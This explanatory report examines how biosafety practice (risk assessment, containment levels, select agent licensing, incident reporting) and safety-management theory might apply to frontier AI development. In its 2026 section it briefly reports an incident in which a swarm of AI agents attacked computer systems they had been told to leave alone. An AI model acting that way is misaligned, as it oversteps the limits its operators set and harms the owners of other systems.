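# Applying safety governance from high-risk laboratories to AI development

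## What safety practices do hazardous laboratories use, and why are they proposed for AI?

Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, toxic chemicals or radioactive material follow safety practices that most other workplaces don't use. Staff assess the risks of an experiment before they start it, a committee may review the plan, the building is designed to contain the hazard, inspectors visit, and workers report what goes wrong. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed that AI developers adopt some of these practices. Their proposals mainly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

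Most of the proposals draw on biology, whose safety rules developed piecemeal. Resnik (2024), in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, dates strong government interest to the 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both researching biological weapons. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different bacteria. They worried about what an altered organism might do outside the laboratory, and in 1974 they called for a voluntary halt until they had agreed on precautions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines in 1976. By 1979 NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had drawn up four levels of laboratory precautions, which institutions around the world now use. Congress tightened the law on theft and misuse in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores to two senators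 and several journalists.

### One experiment from proposal to completion

Suppose a team at an American university wants to test drugs against the virus that causes SARS, the respiratory disease that killed 774 people in 2003 and 2004. The virus escaped from a Beijing laboratory twice during the epidemic, infecting nine people and killing one. The team plans to give the virus a gene that makes infected cells glow, so that a drug's effect is easy to see. This experiment is hypothetical, but a real team would go through the same steps.

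The first step is a risk assessment, which the lead scientist must complete before any work begins, according to the University of Utah's *How to Conduct a Biological Risk Assessment*. The World Health Organization (WHO), in its *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020), divides the assessment into five parts: gather information, evaluate the risks, choose a strategy for controlling them, put the measures in place, and review them. WHO distinguishes a hazard from a risk. A vial of blood containing Ebola virus is a hazard, but it poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood. The team therefore has to consider its procedures and staff as well as the virus. A procedure that throws fine droplets into the air needs more attention than storing a sealed tube in a freezer. WHO also asks the assessor to consider whether the work should go ahead at all.

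Laboratories use the assessment to choose containment precautions. These are grouped into four biosafety levels (BSLs), from BSL-1, for organisms such as harmless *E. coli*, to BSL-4, for Ebola. Laboratories handle the SARS virus at BSL-3, the level for airborne and potentially lethal infections, which uses enclosed and ventilated cabinets, controlled airflow, sealed windows and filtered exhaust air. American laboratories find the details in CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. CDC and NIH describe it as advice, not regulation, but acknowledge that some people use it as regulation.

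Because the team is altering genetic material, its plan then goes to the university's institutional biosafety committee (IBC). NIH requires the institutions it funds to have an IBC with at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution who represent the local community. The SARS virus is also a select agent, which means it is on the US government's list of pathogens and toxins whose holders must register and accept inspection. The university therefore needs federal permission to possess the virus, and the FBI checks the backgrounds of the people who will handle it.

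Training is another safety practice. Stony Brook University makes laboratory directors responsible for ensuring that staff have mastered both the techniques and the safety equipment. A review that WHO cites found that human factors, rather than failures of engineered equipment, caused most of the recent laboratory infections. WHO lists missing or misused protective gear, ignored risk assessments, needlestick injuries and poorly trained staff among the causes.

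*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how inspectors check laboratories in the select agent programme. They carry out a full inspection at registration, before work starts, and another every three years. They also visit at least once in between, often unannounced. Inspectors look over the building, read the records and interview the staff.

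If a tube cracks and infected fluid spills outside the cabinet, everyone leaves the room, anyone exposed gets a medical check, and nobody returns until the droplets have had time to clear. Under NIH Office of Science Policy's *FAQs on Incident Reporting* (2022), a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory must report a spill immediately even if it only *might* have exposed someone. A BSL-2 laboratory must immediately report only overt exposures, and the limit for other significant problems or violations is 30 days. According to Mississippi State University's *NIH Guidelines* page, these reports are meant to find the root cause so that the accident does not recur, and to comply with federal rules.

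An incident is an event that caused harm or could have caused it. A spill that infects nobody is still an incident, called a near miss. WHO tells laboratories to record even an unlabelled container in a freezer as a near miss, because someone must have departed from procedure to leave it there. Federal reporting requirements are narrower. Northern Kentucky University advises its staff that minor spills of low-risk agents generally need no report to NIH if they are properly cleaned up and containment was not breached. A laboratory's own log should therefore include many incidents that are not reported to the government.

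When the experiment ends, the team sterilises its waste with pressurised steam. It periodically tests the steriliser by checking that it kills a sample of heat-resistant spores. The team keeps the remaining vials of virus on an inventory. It also keeps using the written risk assessment, because WHO expects laboratories to revise their procedures based on what the incident investigation found.

### Accidents, misuse and other kinds of hazard

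The inventory is mainly a biosecurity measure. Biosecurity means preventing theft or deliberate misuse of biological agents, while biosafety means preventing accidental infection or release. Anthrax has killed people through failures of both. In 1979 an accident at a laboratory in Sverdlovsk, in the Soviet Union, killed 66 people, and nobody verified what had happened for 15 years because the authorities covered it up. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI eventually named a biodefence researcher at an army laboratory as its suspect. Better air filters might prevent an accidental release, but they would not stop deliberate misuse, which may come from a colleague with authorized access.

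Chemical and radiation laboratories use many of the same safety practices, and WHO recommends its cycle of assessment, control and review for chemicals too, but their hazards behave differently. A chemist can read about a solvent's dangers on the manufacturer's safety data sheet. A radiation worker wears a badge that records the dose received so far, and regulators cap that dose. Solvents and radioactive sources do not multiply after a spill, whereas one infected worker can start an outbreak.

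Chemical safety and biosafety also differ in how much they can rely on learning from accidents. In a comment on Hadshar's *An overview of standards in biosafety and biosecurity* (2023), a reader with a background in industrial chemical safety pointed out that engineers were able to revise their standards over many years and many accidents because even a major explosion stays local. The commenter thought biologists had to act before accidents happened, because a single biological accident of a new kind could be catastrophic worldwide. Those who worry most about advanced AI make the same argument.

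### Where AI development resembles laboratory work

A frontier model goes through roughly four stages. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through a neural network and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The developer doesn't program the resulting abilities individually and discovers many of them only by testing. In evaluation, staff and sometimes outsiders test the model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computers, and for unwanted behaviour, often inside a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. The company may then use the model internally to write software and help with research. Finally, the company releases the model by giving customers access or, for some models, by letting anyone download the weights.

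Of the stages of AI development, evaluation is the most like laboratory work, since people deliberately provoke hazardous behaviour and rely on a barrier to contain it. Training is more like breeding a new strain than working with a known one. Internal use has no good counterpart, because laboratories do not use the pathogens they study to help run the laboratory. Release resembles selling a product, so the rules for cars or medicines may be a better guide than laboratory rules.

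Harm can arise in the first three stages, before any product exists. Thieves can copy the weights of a dangerous model, or an employee can leak them. Anderson-Samways and Acharya treat both as risks of the research phase. In 2023, they described a more speculative risk that a model might come out of training misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

In an interview, a former CDC official who had become a senior figure at a high-containment laboratory explained why regulators of pathogens could not wait for a finished product. The danger in cars or financial services lies in what the research produces, but research on select agents (regulated pathogens and toxins) starts with a dangerous ingredient, so anyone who does it is already handling the hazard. This argument applies only partly to AI, because developers start with data and computer chips, which are not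 dangerous in the way a vial of virus is, and the hazard appears at some point during development.

### Why people proposed the transfer

Anderson-Samways and Acharya give four reasons for drawing lessons from biology: some AI risks may arise during research and development, the worst harms are severe but very hard to forecast, governments have few AI experts, and the technology changes too fast for regulations to keep up. Research on dangerous pathogens shares all four features to some extent, so its regulators have already faced the problems that AI regulators will meet.

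The paper finds the American programme's record mixed, though it judges the programme fairly effective at controlling the research phase. Federal inspectors mostly know their subject, but the paper doubts that governments could repeat this with AI, where they have struggled to hire. The paper considers the programme weak on uncertainty because its list covers pathogens already known to be dangerous and misses those that somebody might engineer, which are the closer parallel to a new AI model. The paper also calls the programme's failure to anticipate new risks a major failing in such a fast-moving field. Of the four problems, control during research is the only one for which the programme offers AI regulators a fairly straightforward model. For uncertain harms, the paper prefers Canada's system, which adds risk-based regulation (judging the hazards of each case before work begins) to a list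 of known dangers.

These judgements rest on modest evidence: published data, other people's assessments and interviews with three former CDC officials. The two researchers also say that some of their lessons for AI come from ideas that AI specialists already favoured, for which the laboratory programme is only an interesting model. A specialist in biological risk told Hadshar that there is often no good evidence that a particular standard reduces risk. People who propose copying laboratory rules tend to assume that the rules work, but several of the rules have never been shown to.

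### The comparison from 2023 to 2026

Three detailed comparisons appeared within six months of each other. *Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI* (stepanlos, 2023), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June, goes through the American biosafety manual point by point and suggests an AI equivalent for most of it. For instance, a pathogen's transmissibility might correspond to a model's ability to copy itself. Stepanlos, who disclaimed any expertise in biosafety, noted a difference that later writers often overlook. Laboratory staff have an obvious reason to follow the rules, since they are the first to fall ill, but AI staff face no such immediate danger. AI guidelines might therefore have to be legally binding, although the biological ones are advisory.

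Hadshar's survey of biological standards followed in July. Arb Research, a consultancy, commissioned it on behalf of Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who was looking for precedents for AI standards. *Catching bugs*, published in December, credits a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from the same year with identifying the select agent programme as a rare case of regulation that covers research. By then Anthropic, one of the frontier developers, had already named its AI Safety Levels after the biosafety levels.

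Some later proposals address work that combines AI and laboratory research. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the research institute GovAI, covers AI that assists biological research. It proposes a central registry of incidents and near misses in such work, built on laboratories' existing reporting systems. It also proposes physical containment standards for "self-driving" laboratories, where machines run the experiments. These standards would include conditions under which an experiment must stop for review.

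The comparison reached a wider public in 2026. In *Regulate or die!*, Honigsbaum (2026) likened that September's warnings from AI executives to the long dispute over gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new or enhanced properties, and asked whether the predictions of doom were exaggerated. By then the debate could draw on real events, including the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems they had been told to leave alone.

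In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, published on 20 October, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) retells the year's AI news as a story about leaking viruses. A novel virus escapes from "Lab 1" and infects a competitor. Another reaches Europe, and Lab 1 admits this only when its victims are about to report it. "Lab 2", recognisably Anthropic, boasts of engineering viruses too dangerous for most people to know about, and leaks some of its own. Lab 1's viruses escape again and infect the government of Australia, and then Labs 3 and 4 announce breaches too. Throughout, an imaginary member of the public asks, with growing alarm, whether somebody should investigate, whether the work can safely continue, and whether Congress is still there.

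Rasmussen is joking, but also complaining about a double standard. Virologists answer to their institutions and to local and federal authorities, Rasmussen writes, and "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks", yet outsiders say that they cannot be trusted to regulate themselves. AI companies continue to regulate themselves despite reporting repeated escapes. The contrast is fair for a university team working with the SARS virus, because the team needs permissions before it can open a vial.

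Rasmussen's satire is less fair to biology as a whole. Hadshar found that most American biological standards are voluntary, with the select agent rules the main exception, and that a rich private citizen could legally build a pathogenic flu virus in a basement if the purpose was peaceful. Biology also has a history of self-regulation. An organiser of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA, told Hadshar that the recommendations were partly a defensive move to keep the matter out of the hands of Congress and the public. The satire also draws some of its force from readers' knowledge that viruses kill people, though in Rasmussen's telling the first leaks went unnoticed because hardly anyone fell ill.

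## When do written rules keep people safe, and when does learning from events work better?

The hypothetical SARS team used two approaches to safety at once. The first was rule-based safety management: written procedures set out in advance what staff had to do, such as opening infected samples only inside a ventilated cabinet, and inspectors checked that they did it. The second was feedback-based safety management, which means collecting reports of what happened and changing practice in response. The team kept a log of incidents so that if one type of tube kept cracking, it could notice the pattern and buy a different type. Most hazardous workplaces do some of both, but the two can conflict. For example, if a laboratory punishes every departure from its rules, staff will probably report fewer of them.

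### Following a plan and responding to results

Jens Rasmussen's 1997 paper *Risk management in a dynamic society* offers a way to compare written rules with learning from events. Rasmussen (not the virologist who wrote the satire) was a safety researcher at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, where his group began by designing safety systems for industrial plants. Accident records then led the group to study the plants' operators, next the managers who set the operators' working conditions, and finally the laws that shaped the managers' priorities. Rasmussen came to see all these levels as parts of a single control problem, that of keeping a dangerous process inside safe limits.

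Engineers distinguish open-loop control from closed-loop control. A heater on a timer is open-loop because it runs from six to nine however warm the room is, whereas one with a thermostat is closed-loop because the room's temperature determines whether it runs. Rasmussen finds the same difference in factories. Under open-loop management, planners forecast the year from last year's results, managers treat departures from the plan as errors to correct, and nobody revises the plan until the year ends. This method can handle only the disturbances that planners predicted. Under closed-loop management, the factory adjusts production as orders come in.

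Open-loop managers may constantly check whether staff followed the plan, but this doesn't tell them whether the plan works. For example, an inspector can confirm that every worker wore a respirator without finding out that the respirators leak.

In *Safety management*, Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2012) draw on their experience at the Swedish energy company Vattenfall to explain why plants often relied on open-loop control for emergencies before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A response that experts have worked out beforehand is likely to be faster and better than one that operators improvise. However, someone must prepare a response for every situation that might occur.

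Closed-loop control adapts better but requires more information. Rasmussen writes, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." Wahlström and Rollenhagen list four conditions for successful control: a model that predicts what an action will do, a way to infer the system's state from measurements, the means to change that state, and an agreed way of telling good outcomes from bad ones. In a BSL-3 laboratory, staff know that inward airflow keeps droplets from escaping, a gauge shows the air pressure, a fan can change it, and everyone agrees that work stops when the pressure fails. Without the gauge, staff would have to guess how to adjust the fan.

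### Why work drifts towards danger

Rasmussen doubted that written rules could keep a workplace safe on their own, partly because nobody follows them exactly. People who write instructions usually have one task in mind, while the worker has several to do at once. Civil servants sometimes protest by doing exactly what the rules require, which has the effect of a strike. Even nuclear operators modify their instructions. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find somebody who broke a rule, often by following normal practice in that workplace.

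These departures tend to make work less safe. Rasmussen describes work as happening within three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt beyond one, the workload becomes unbearable beyond another, and the work becomes unsafe beyond the third. Staff constantly try small variations in how they do things, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of molecules in a gas. But managers push for lower costs and workers prefer less effort, so the variations that persist move the work away from bankruptcy and exhaustion and towards the safety boundary, even if nobody decides to be unsafe.

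Extra layers of protection can hide the drift. If a plant has several barriers against an accident, bypassing one has no visible effect, so the person who did it gets no warning. Whether the shortcut is dangerous depends on what people in other departments have done to the other barriers.

Rasmussen illustrates this with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry carried too many passengers. Managers had moved the ship to a port with a different berth and put the crew under time pressure. Each group was saving money or time in its own area, and none could see how all the decisions combined. Rasmussen finds the same pattern in court reports on the chemical leak at Bhopal and the reactor explosion at Chernobyl, and concludes that if one "root cause" had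 been removed, another would probably have triggered the accident. The argument is persuasive about these disasters, but because it draws only on organisations that failed, it cannot show how many others felt the same pressures and stayed safe.

Three remedies follow from this picture. Engineers can widen the safety margin, but people often use up the extra room, as drivers may do when they get better brakes. Managers can run campaigns to strengthen safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that shape how an organisation treats risk in daily work. Rasmussen thinks this helps only while the campaign keeps countering the pressure to save money and effort. He prefers the third remedy, showing workers where the boundary lies and letting them practise coping near it. This suits pilots, who can crash repeatedly in a simulator. It suits virologists less well, because they can rehearse a spill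 with harmless liquid but can't rehearse an outbreak.

### Three strategies for different sizes of accident

How much a workplace can learn from accidents depends on how often they happen and how bad they are. Rasmussen describes three safety strategies that different industries developed for different hazards.

Managers can use statistics to improve safety when accidents are small and frequent, such as injuries on a building site. The hazards are numerous and hard to define, but accidents are common enough that managers can measure safety directly by counting deaths and injuries that lead to lost working time. They study past accidents and remove the most common causes.

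Hotel fires, plane crashes and train collisions are too rare for a monthly count to be much use, but investigators can learn a lot from each one. They study the latest accident in detail, engineers redesign whatever failed, and the industry adds another defence. Between accidents, managers check whether the defences are still in place.

A reactor meltdown is so damaging that society will not wait to learn from a series of them. Designers have to predict how one might happen. In probabilistic risk analysis, analysts work out which combinations of failures would lead to a disaster and estimate the probability of each. The designers then install several independent protective systems, so that a full-scale accident requires all of them to fail at once. Operators may never see all of them fail together, but they can test each system separately.

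The analysis also determines what operators must do afterwards. If analysts assumed that a backup pump would start 99 times out of 100, operators have to keep testing it, and a worse result means the plant is less safe than the analysts estimated. Prediction therefore also needs feedback, but it comes from testing safety barriers like the pump rather than from disasters.

This third strategy works best for a well-defined hazard in a system whose structure determines how an accident would unfold. A nuclear plant comes close to this description. In 1997, Rasmussen wrote that identifying the limits of safe operation for less structured work was still a research problem. Even good analysis can miss possible accidents. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*, a personal essay on risk analysis, discusses accidents that arise from rare combinations of events in well-tested and well-analysed systems.

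A single laboratory may need all three strategies. It can count needlestick injuries, redesign its equipment after a centrifuge leaks, and try to predict how a pathogen could escape and start an epidemic. A manager who cites a low injury rate as evidence that an epidemic is unlikely, for example, is applying the wrong strategy.

### How much a clean record proves

This example uses invented numbers to show why the strategies differ. Suppose a team repeats a hazardous operation, such as a laboratory procedure or a test of an AI model in a sandbox. The team has completed *n* runs without a severe event and wants to know how high the risk could still be.

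If each run has a probability *p* of a severe event, and the runs are independent, the probability of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record this long would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is close to e^(−*pn*), so *pn* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*. After 100 clean runs, the team can say only that the rate is probably below 3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 clean runs. At 100 runs a week that takes almost six years, and the team has to restart the count after any important change to the procedure or equipment.

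Near misses can provide information much sooner than severe events. Suppose the severe event occurs once in 10,000 runs and near misses are 300 times as common. The team should see about 30 near misses in 1,000 runs. If it improves the procedure and halves the rate, the next 1,000 runs should produce about 15. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 28, so the drop suggests that the change helped but doesn't prove it. Making the same comparison with severe events would take about 300,000 runs before the change and as many again after it.

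The calculation works only if near misses and disasters have the same causes. Suppose that 27 of the 30 near misses were mislabelled tubes and three were airflow failures, and that only an airflow failure could let the virus out. If the team introduces barcodes that eliminate the labelling errors, reports fall by 90%, but the risk of an escape doesn't change. To know which reports matter, the team needs some theory of how an escape would happen, which it can't get just by collecting more reports.

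The figures also depend on honest reporting. If staff fear punishment and stop reporting half of the near misses they see, the number logged falls from 30 to 15, just as it would if the work had become twice as safe.

A team can avoid the need for 30,000 runs by testing each barrier separately and predicting the combined risk. Suppose three barriers contain the virus, and the team tests each one 300 times without a failure. By the same rule, each barrier probably fails less than once in 100 uses. If the barriers fail independently, all three should fail together less than about once in a million runs. This estimate takes 900 tests, whereas direct observation would take three million runs. But if a power cut disables all three barriers once in 10,000 runs, the true risk is at least a hundred times the calculated one. Rasmussen's account of drift gives another reason to doubt that the barriers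 fail independently, because the same pressure to save money may weaken all of them at once.

### Which errors can a society afford?

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that people relied far too much on prevention. He made his case in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to *American Scientist* dated four days after the Three Mile Island accident began. He argued that people learn by making mistakes, and that demanding a guarantee against error before every trial would stop anyone from doing anything new. The steam engine would have failed such a test. Fewer trials also mean that more errors stay undiscovered.

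Wildavsky called preventing harm in advance "anticipation" and overcoming it after it occurs "resilience". People can imagine endless possible harms, and a society that spends its resources guarding against all of them has less left to deal with one that nobody imagined. Wildavsky would guard against only the most likely or most dangerous harms and keep enough variety to cope with the rest. For example, a country with several energy sources can survive a serious problem with one of them.

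This argument called for a different balance but did not reject prevention. A year earlier, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) had argued that when a slight error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people must anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. Wildavsky's later book, *Searching for Safety*, still held that learning from error was usually better, but accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

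Wildavsky, a leading advocate of trial and error, made an exception for harm on the largest scale. The 1979 letter mocks cautious people by comparing them to a film gangster who warns an accomplice that his first mistake will be his last. For a new virus that spreads before anyone notices it, that warning could be literally true. People still disagree about which hazards the exception should cover. Wildavsky did not include nuclear power, even in the week of the accident.

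### Conditions for each approach

These arguments suggest six questions to ask about any safety practice. The table shows what fixed rules, prediction and feedback each require.

| Question | Fixed rules | Prediction | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people know the hazard? | Yes, before work starts | Yes, in enough detail to model an accident | Not fully; reports can reveal it |
| Do they know how to control it? | Yes; the rule states how | Yes, with barriers they can test | Not at first; they can try changes and compare |
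| Are warning signs frequent? | Not necessary | Necessary for the barriers, not for the disaster | Necessary |
| Can people tolerate errors? | Not necessary | Not necessary | Yes, at least the errors they learn from |
| How fast does the work change? | More slowly than the rules | More slowly than the analysis | More slowly than reports arrive |
| Do people report honestly? | Helpful, to find rules that fail | Necessary for test results | Essential |

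A fixed rule works well for sterilising infected waste. Biologists know the hazard and know that pressurised steam removes it, and neither fact is likely to change soon. It would be foolish to find out by trial and error how little steam is enough. Feedback works better for choosing gloves that let staff handle small tubes without dropping them, because drops are common, a drop inside a cabinet is usually harmless, and staff know more about handling the tubes than whoever writes the manual.

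Learning from events can help even with a catastrophic hazard, provided that smaller events give warning of it and the harm they do is tolerable. For example, people can learn a lot from an airflow alarm that goes off while no sample is open, and little harm is done. Learning from events can't prevent a disaster that is itself the first sign of trouble.

The pace of change affects all three approaches. Rasmussen cites an estimate that American regulators take six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules, by which time an industry may be using different equipment. Feedback works better when technology changes quickly, but if a company changes its system every month and gets one relevant report a year, each report describes a system that is no longer in use.

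The hardest case combines a poorly understood hazard, fast change and errors too harmful to accept. A fixed rule may address the wrong danger, analysts have no reliable model, and waiting to learn from experience is too dangerous. People can then change the work to fit the safety methods they have, by slowing it down, trying it first on a smaller scale or with a weaker organism, or deciding not to do it. Judging whether AI development is such a case requires facts about AI as well as safety theory.

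### What a regulator can require

Another difficulty is that regulators usually know less about the work than the companies do. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three points at which a regulator can step in. The regulator can tell companies what equipment or steps to use, set a result for them to achieve, or require them to plan how they will control their own risks. The third approach is called management-based regulation.

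Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice of regulation depends on how easily the harm can be measured and how similar and stable companies are. If a regulator can cheaply measure the harm, such as pollution from a chimney, it can set a limit and let each company find the cheapest way to meet it. If companies are similar and their technology is stable, the regulator can prescribe the equipment, because one solution will suit nearly all of them. Where the harm is hard to measure and companies differ or change quickly, neither method works well, and the case for management-based regulation is strongest.

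Meat inspection shows how the method works. American inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which does little to detect bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry processors to write their own plans. A company must identify what could contaminate the food at each stage and find the points where it can control the danger. It sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and decides how to monitor it. When a batch fails to meet a limit, the company must find the cause, prevent a recurrence and keep the affected food off the market. Government staff can examine the plan and records and take their own samples, but they do not approve the plan in advance.

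In Rasmussen's terms, the government requires each company to build a closed loop and then checks that it works. After Bhopal, the United States adopted a similar approach for chemical plants, requiring a hazard analysis for each process and a compliance audit every three years. Pathogen regulation still relies more on checklists, which suit well-known organisms better than newly engineered ones.

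A company may also write an excellent plan and never act on it. Coglianese and Lazer warn that flexibility may not deliver its benefits, because a company that does not share the public's goals may not carry out a costly plan. A Massachusetts law makes this easy because it requires large users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but does not require them to follow the plan, which also stays confidential. If an inspector checks only that a plan exists, the regulator is back to open-loop control.

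### Do strict rules teach people to ignore them?

Safety researchers disagree about what it means when a worker breaks a rule. *Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviewed research since 1986 and found two opposing models of safety rules. In one, experts write comprehensive rules, workers obey them, and a violation is bad behaviour that managers should suppress. In the other, workers are the experts, written rules never fit every situation, and competence includes knowing how to adapt them.

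*Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism* (Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues, 2022) draws on Hale and Borys's review to set out the weaknesses of each model. The top-down model helps novices and makes it easy for inspectors to spot violations, but it treats workers as robots and deals with every exception by adding another rule. The bottom-up model draws on experience, but the real rules may never get written down, so newcomers struggle to learn them and nobody outside the group can check them for risks.

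Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues then looked for both models in a Dutch air force squadron. They interviewed 12 of its 55 staff and collected 33 situations in which the organisation's goals conflicted, for instance when a procedure for booking training land took at least two weeks. Staff had found their own solutions in 22 of these situations, and 12 of the solutions broke a rule. The researchers judged that three of these 12 slightly increased the safety risk and two reduced it, while all 12 improved productivity.

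The squadron therefore offers little support for the belief that every violation makes work more dangerous. It doesn't show that violations are safe either, because the researchers chose a unit they expected to be inventive and rated the risks from descriptions, without accident data. More worryingly, nobody had tested any of the solutions for new risks or added them to the official rules. Nine of the solutions stayed hidden from people outside the unit, so the rest of the air force couldn't copy the good ones or stop the bad ones.

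*Regulatory Overload* (Hale, Borys and Adams, 2011) argues more broadly against detailed rules. It cites research on nuclear plants and railways which found that having so many rules made them less effective. It also argues that regulators get more blame for a disaster than for an unnecessary rule, so the rulebook keeps growing. Companies may respond by replacing skilled staff, who can judge a new situation, with cheaper staff who follow instructions. The Mercatus Center, the free-market research centre that supported the paper, adds that workers who no longer feel responsible for safety may follow useless rules blindly, or concentrate on breaking rules without getting caught.

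If a laboratory demands the same elaborate precautions for harmless *E. coli* as for a lethal virus, staff who know that most of the precautions are pointless may stop taking the important ones seriously. The evidence is thinner for government regulation than for workplace rules. Hale and colleagues found only limited empirical research on how the volume of safety regulation affects companies, so they extended findings from the workplace to regulation.

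Some rules must hold without exception, because people who break them without harm can wrongly conclude that they are safe. In 1999, workers at a uranium plant in Tokai, Japan, poured uranium solution into a tank from buckets instead of using the approved equipment. The earlier buckets gave no sign of danger, but eventually too much uranium collected in the tank and a nuclear chain reaction began. Two of the workers died. Similarly, a technician who has skipped a precaution 200 times without harm may feel sure that it is unnecessary, but has shown only that the risk is probably below 1.5% each time. That may be good enough when the worst outcome is a cut finger, but it is nowhere near good enough when the outcome could be an epidemic.

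Leaving workers to decide when to adapt a procedure can also be unfair to them. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, describes a double bind in which operators may go wrong either by following a procedure they should have adapted or by trying to adapt one. With a clear rule against exceptions, workers at least know which choice the organisation will support.

Both sides can be right about different rules. Provan and Rae (2019), in *Rules and Procedures*, a chapter for safety professionals, distinguish rules that set hard boundaries from those that guide high-risk work or serve as a resource for people doing a job, and they warn against "safety clutter". Wahlström and Rollenhagen similarly write that staff who directly control a hazardous process should typically follow instructions exactly, while support departments can treat them more as a guide. To find the rules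 that matter most, managers can identify the sets of rules that would be most dangerous to break, as HSE's *Why is good procedure design important?* recommends to British employers.

A rule that allows no exceptions can still be revised. Hale and Borys propose a system in which monitoring and adapting rules is central to managing them. A technician who thinks an airflow rule is wrong would still stop work when the alarm sounds, then report the problem so the laboratory could test a better rule before anyone relied on it.

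## What do laboratory licensing and containment levels achieve, and what have AI companies copied?

A US team studying the SARS virus can't legally keep it without permission from the Federal Select Agent Program, which can revoke that permission. Biosafety levels describe suitable precautions, but on their own they are only advice. In 2023 Anthropic adapted the idea of levels for its AI models, while others proposed that governments license AI development.

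### How a laboratory gets and keeps its licence

Congress laid the basis for the programme in 1996, after an American illegally obtained plague bacteria by mail order. The first rules covered only transfers between laboratories. After the anthrax letters, Congress extended them to anyone who possessed or used a listed pathogen. The CDC now oversees agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture oversees those that threaten animals and plants. This history comes from *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress.

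To register, the SARS team's university must name a "responsible official", who answers for compliance, and write plans for security, biosafety and emergencies. The official then requests access for each person who will handle the virus. The FBI receives a form and two fingerprint cards for every applicant (Haines and Gronvall, 2023, *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*). A felony conviction or unlawful drug use can disqualify someone. The Federal Select Agent Program (2022) reports that it denied access to 22 people in 2021.

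The riskiest agents, such as Ebola virus, belong to Tier 1 and carry extra rules. The paper *Trimming tiers* lists the standard and Tier 1 requirements side by side. A Tier 1 laboratory needs at least three security barriers. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must delay an intruder until they do. Staff also undergo continuing checks, in which they report changes in their own or their colleagues' lives that might make them unsuitable for the work.

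Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which lasts for up to three years and names the agents the laboratory may hold. If the SARS team later wants to study a different select agent, the university must apply to amend its registration. Inspectors work through checklists. One or two can inspect a simple laboratory in a day, while a large one can take ten inspectors a couple of weeks. Since February 2017 the programme's policy has been not to announce visits between renewals. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite a survey of about 2,250 violations in which unannounced inspections found more of the high-risk ones, and two former officials told them that laboratories clean up, or even fudge data, before a scheduled visit.

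Even a registered team needs separate permission for some experiments. Suppose the SARS team finds a drug that works and wants to test whether the virus could become resistant to it, by growing the virus in rising doses of the drug and keeping whatever survives. This could be a "restricted experiment", a term that covers giving a select agent drug resistance that could make a disease harder to control, and making DNA that encodes the deadliest toxins (Smith, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2023, *Review of Restricted Experiment Requests, Division of Select Agents and Toxins*). In late 2021 CDC added to the category experiments that combine virulence genes from the SARS virus with the virus that causes COVID-19.

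Reviewers ask whether doctors in the United States or abroad use the drug against the disease, whether other treatments exist, and whether the team plans to keep the resistant strains. Each approval covers one scientist at one institution and comes with conditions, such as destroying the strains when the study ends.

If inspectors find a serious violation, the programme can suspend or revoke the registration, and the laboratory must immediately stop using the agents concerned. It may also face fines or prosecution.

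### What the enforcement figures can show

From 2003 to 2016 the programme suspended or revoked the registrations of 10 institutions. Anderson-Samways and Acharya call this a reasonably high proportion of the roughly 300 registered in 2016 (GAO counted 276 that December). But the ten cases are spread over 14 years, so if the number of laboratories had stayed near 276, the programme would have acted about once for every 390 years of laboratory operation. The count also leaves out applicants who, according to the former inspectors, never got a certificate.

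The figures for restricted experiments are more detailed. *Science Experiments Blocked Due to Safety Risks* (Aftergood, 2015) provides the figures for the earlier period in this table, and Smith and colleagues provide those for the later one.

| | 2006–2013 | 2014–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests reviewed | 618 | 113 |
| Met the definition of a restricted experiment | 91 | 20 |
| Approved | 31 | 12 |
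| Denied | 60 | 8 |

All eight experiments denied in the later period would have introduced drug resistance that could compromise the control of a disease. Eleven of the 12 approvals were for work on DNA that encodes botulinum toxin. Smith and colleagues suggest that requests fell because laboratories had learned which experiments need review. That is plausible, but scientists may also have given up proposing such work or asking about it. Smith and colleagues all work for the CDC division that makes these decisions, so they are reporting on their own agency's record.

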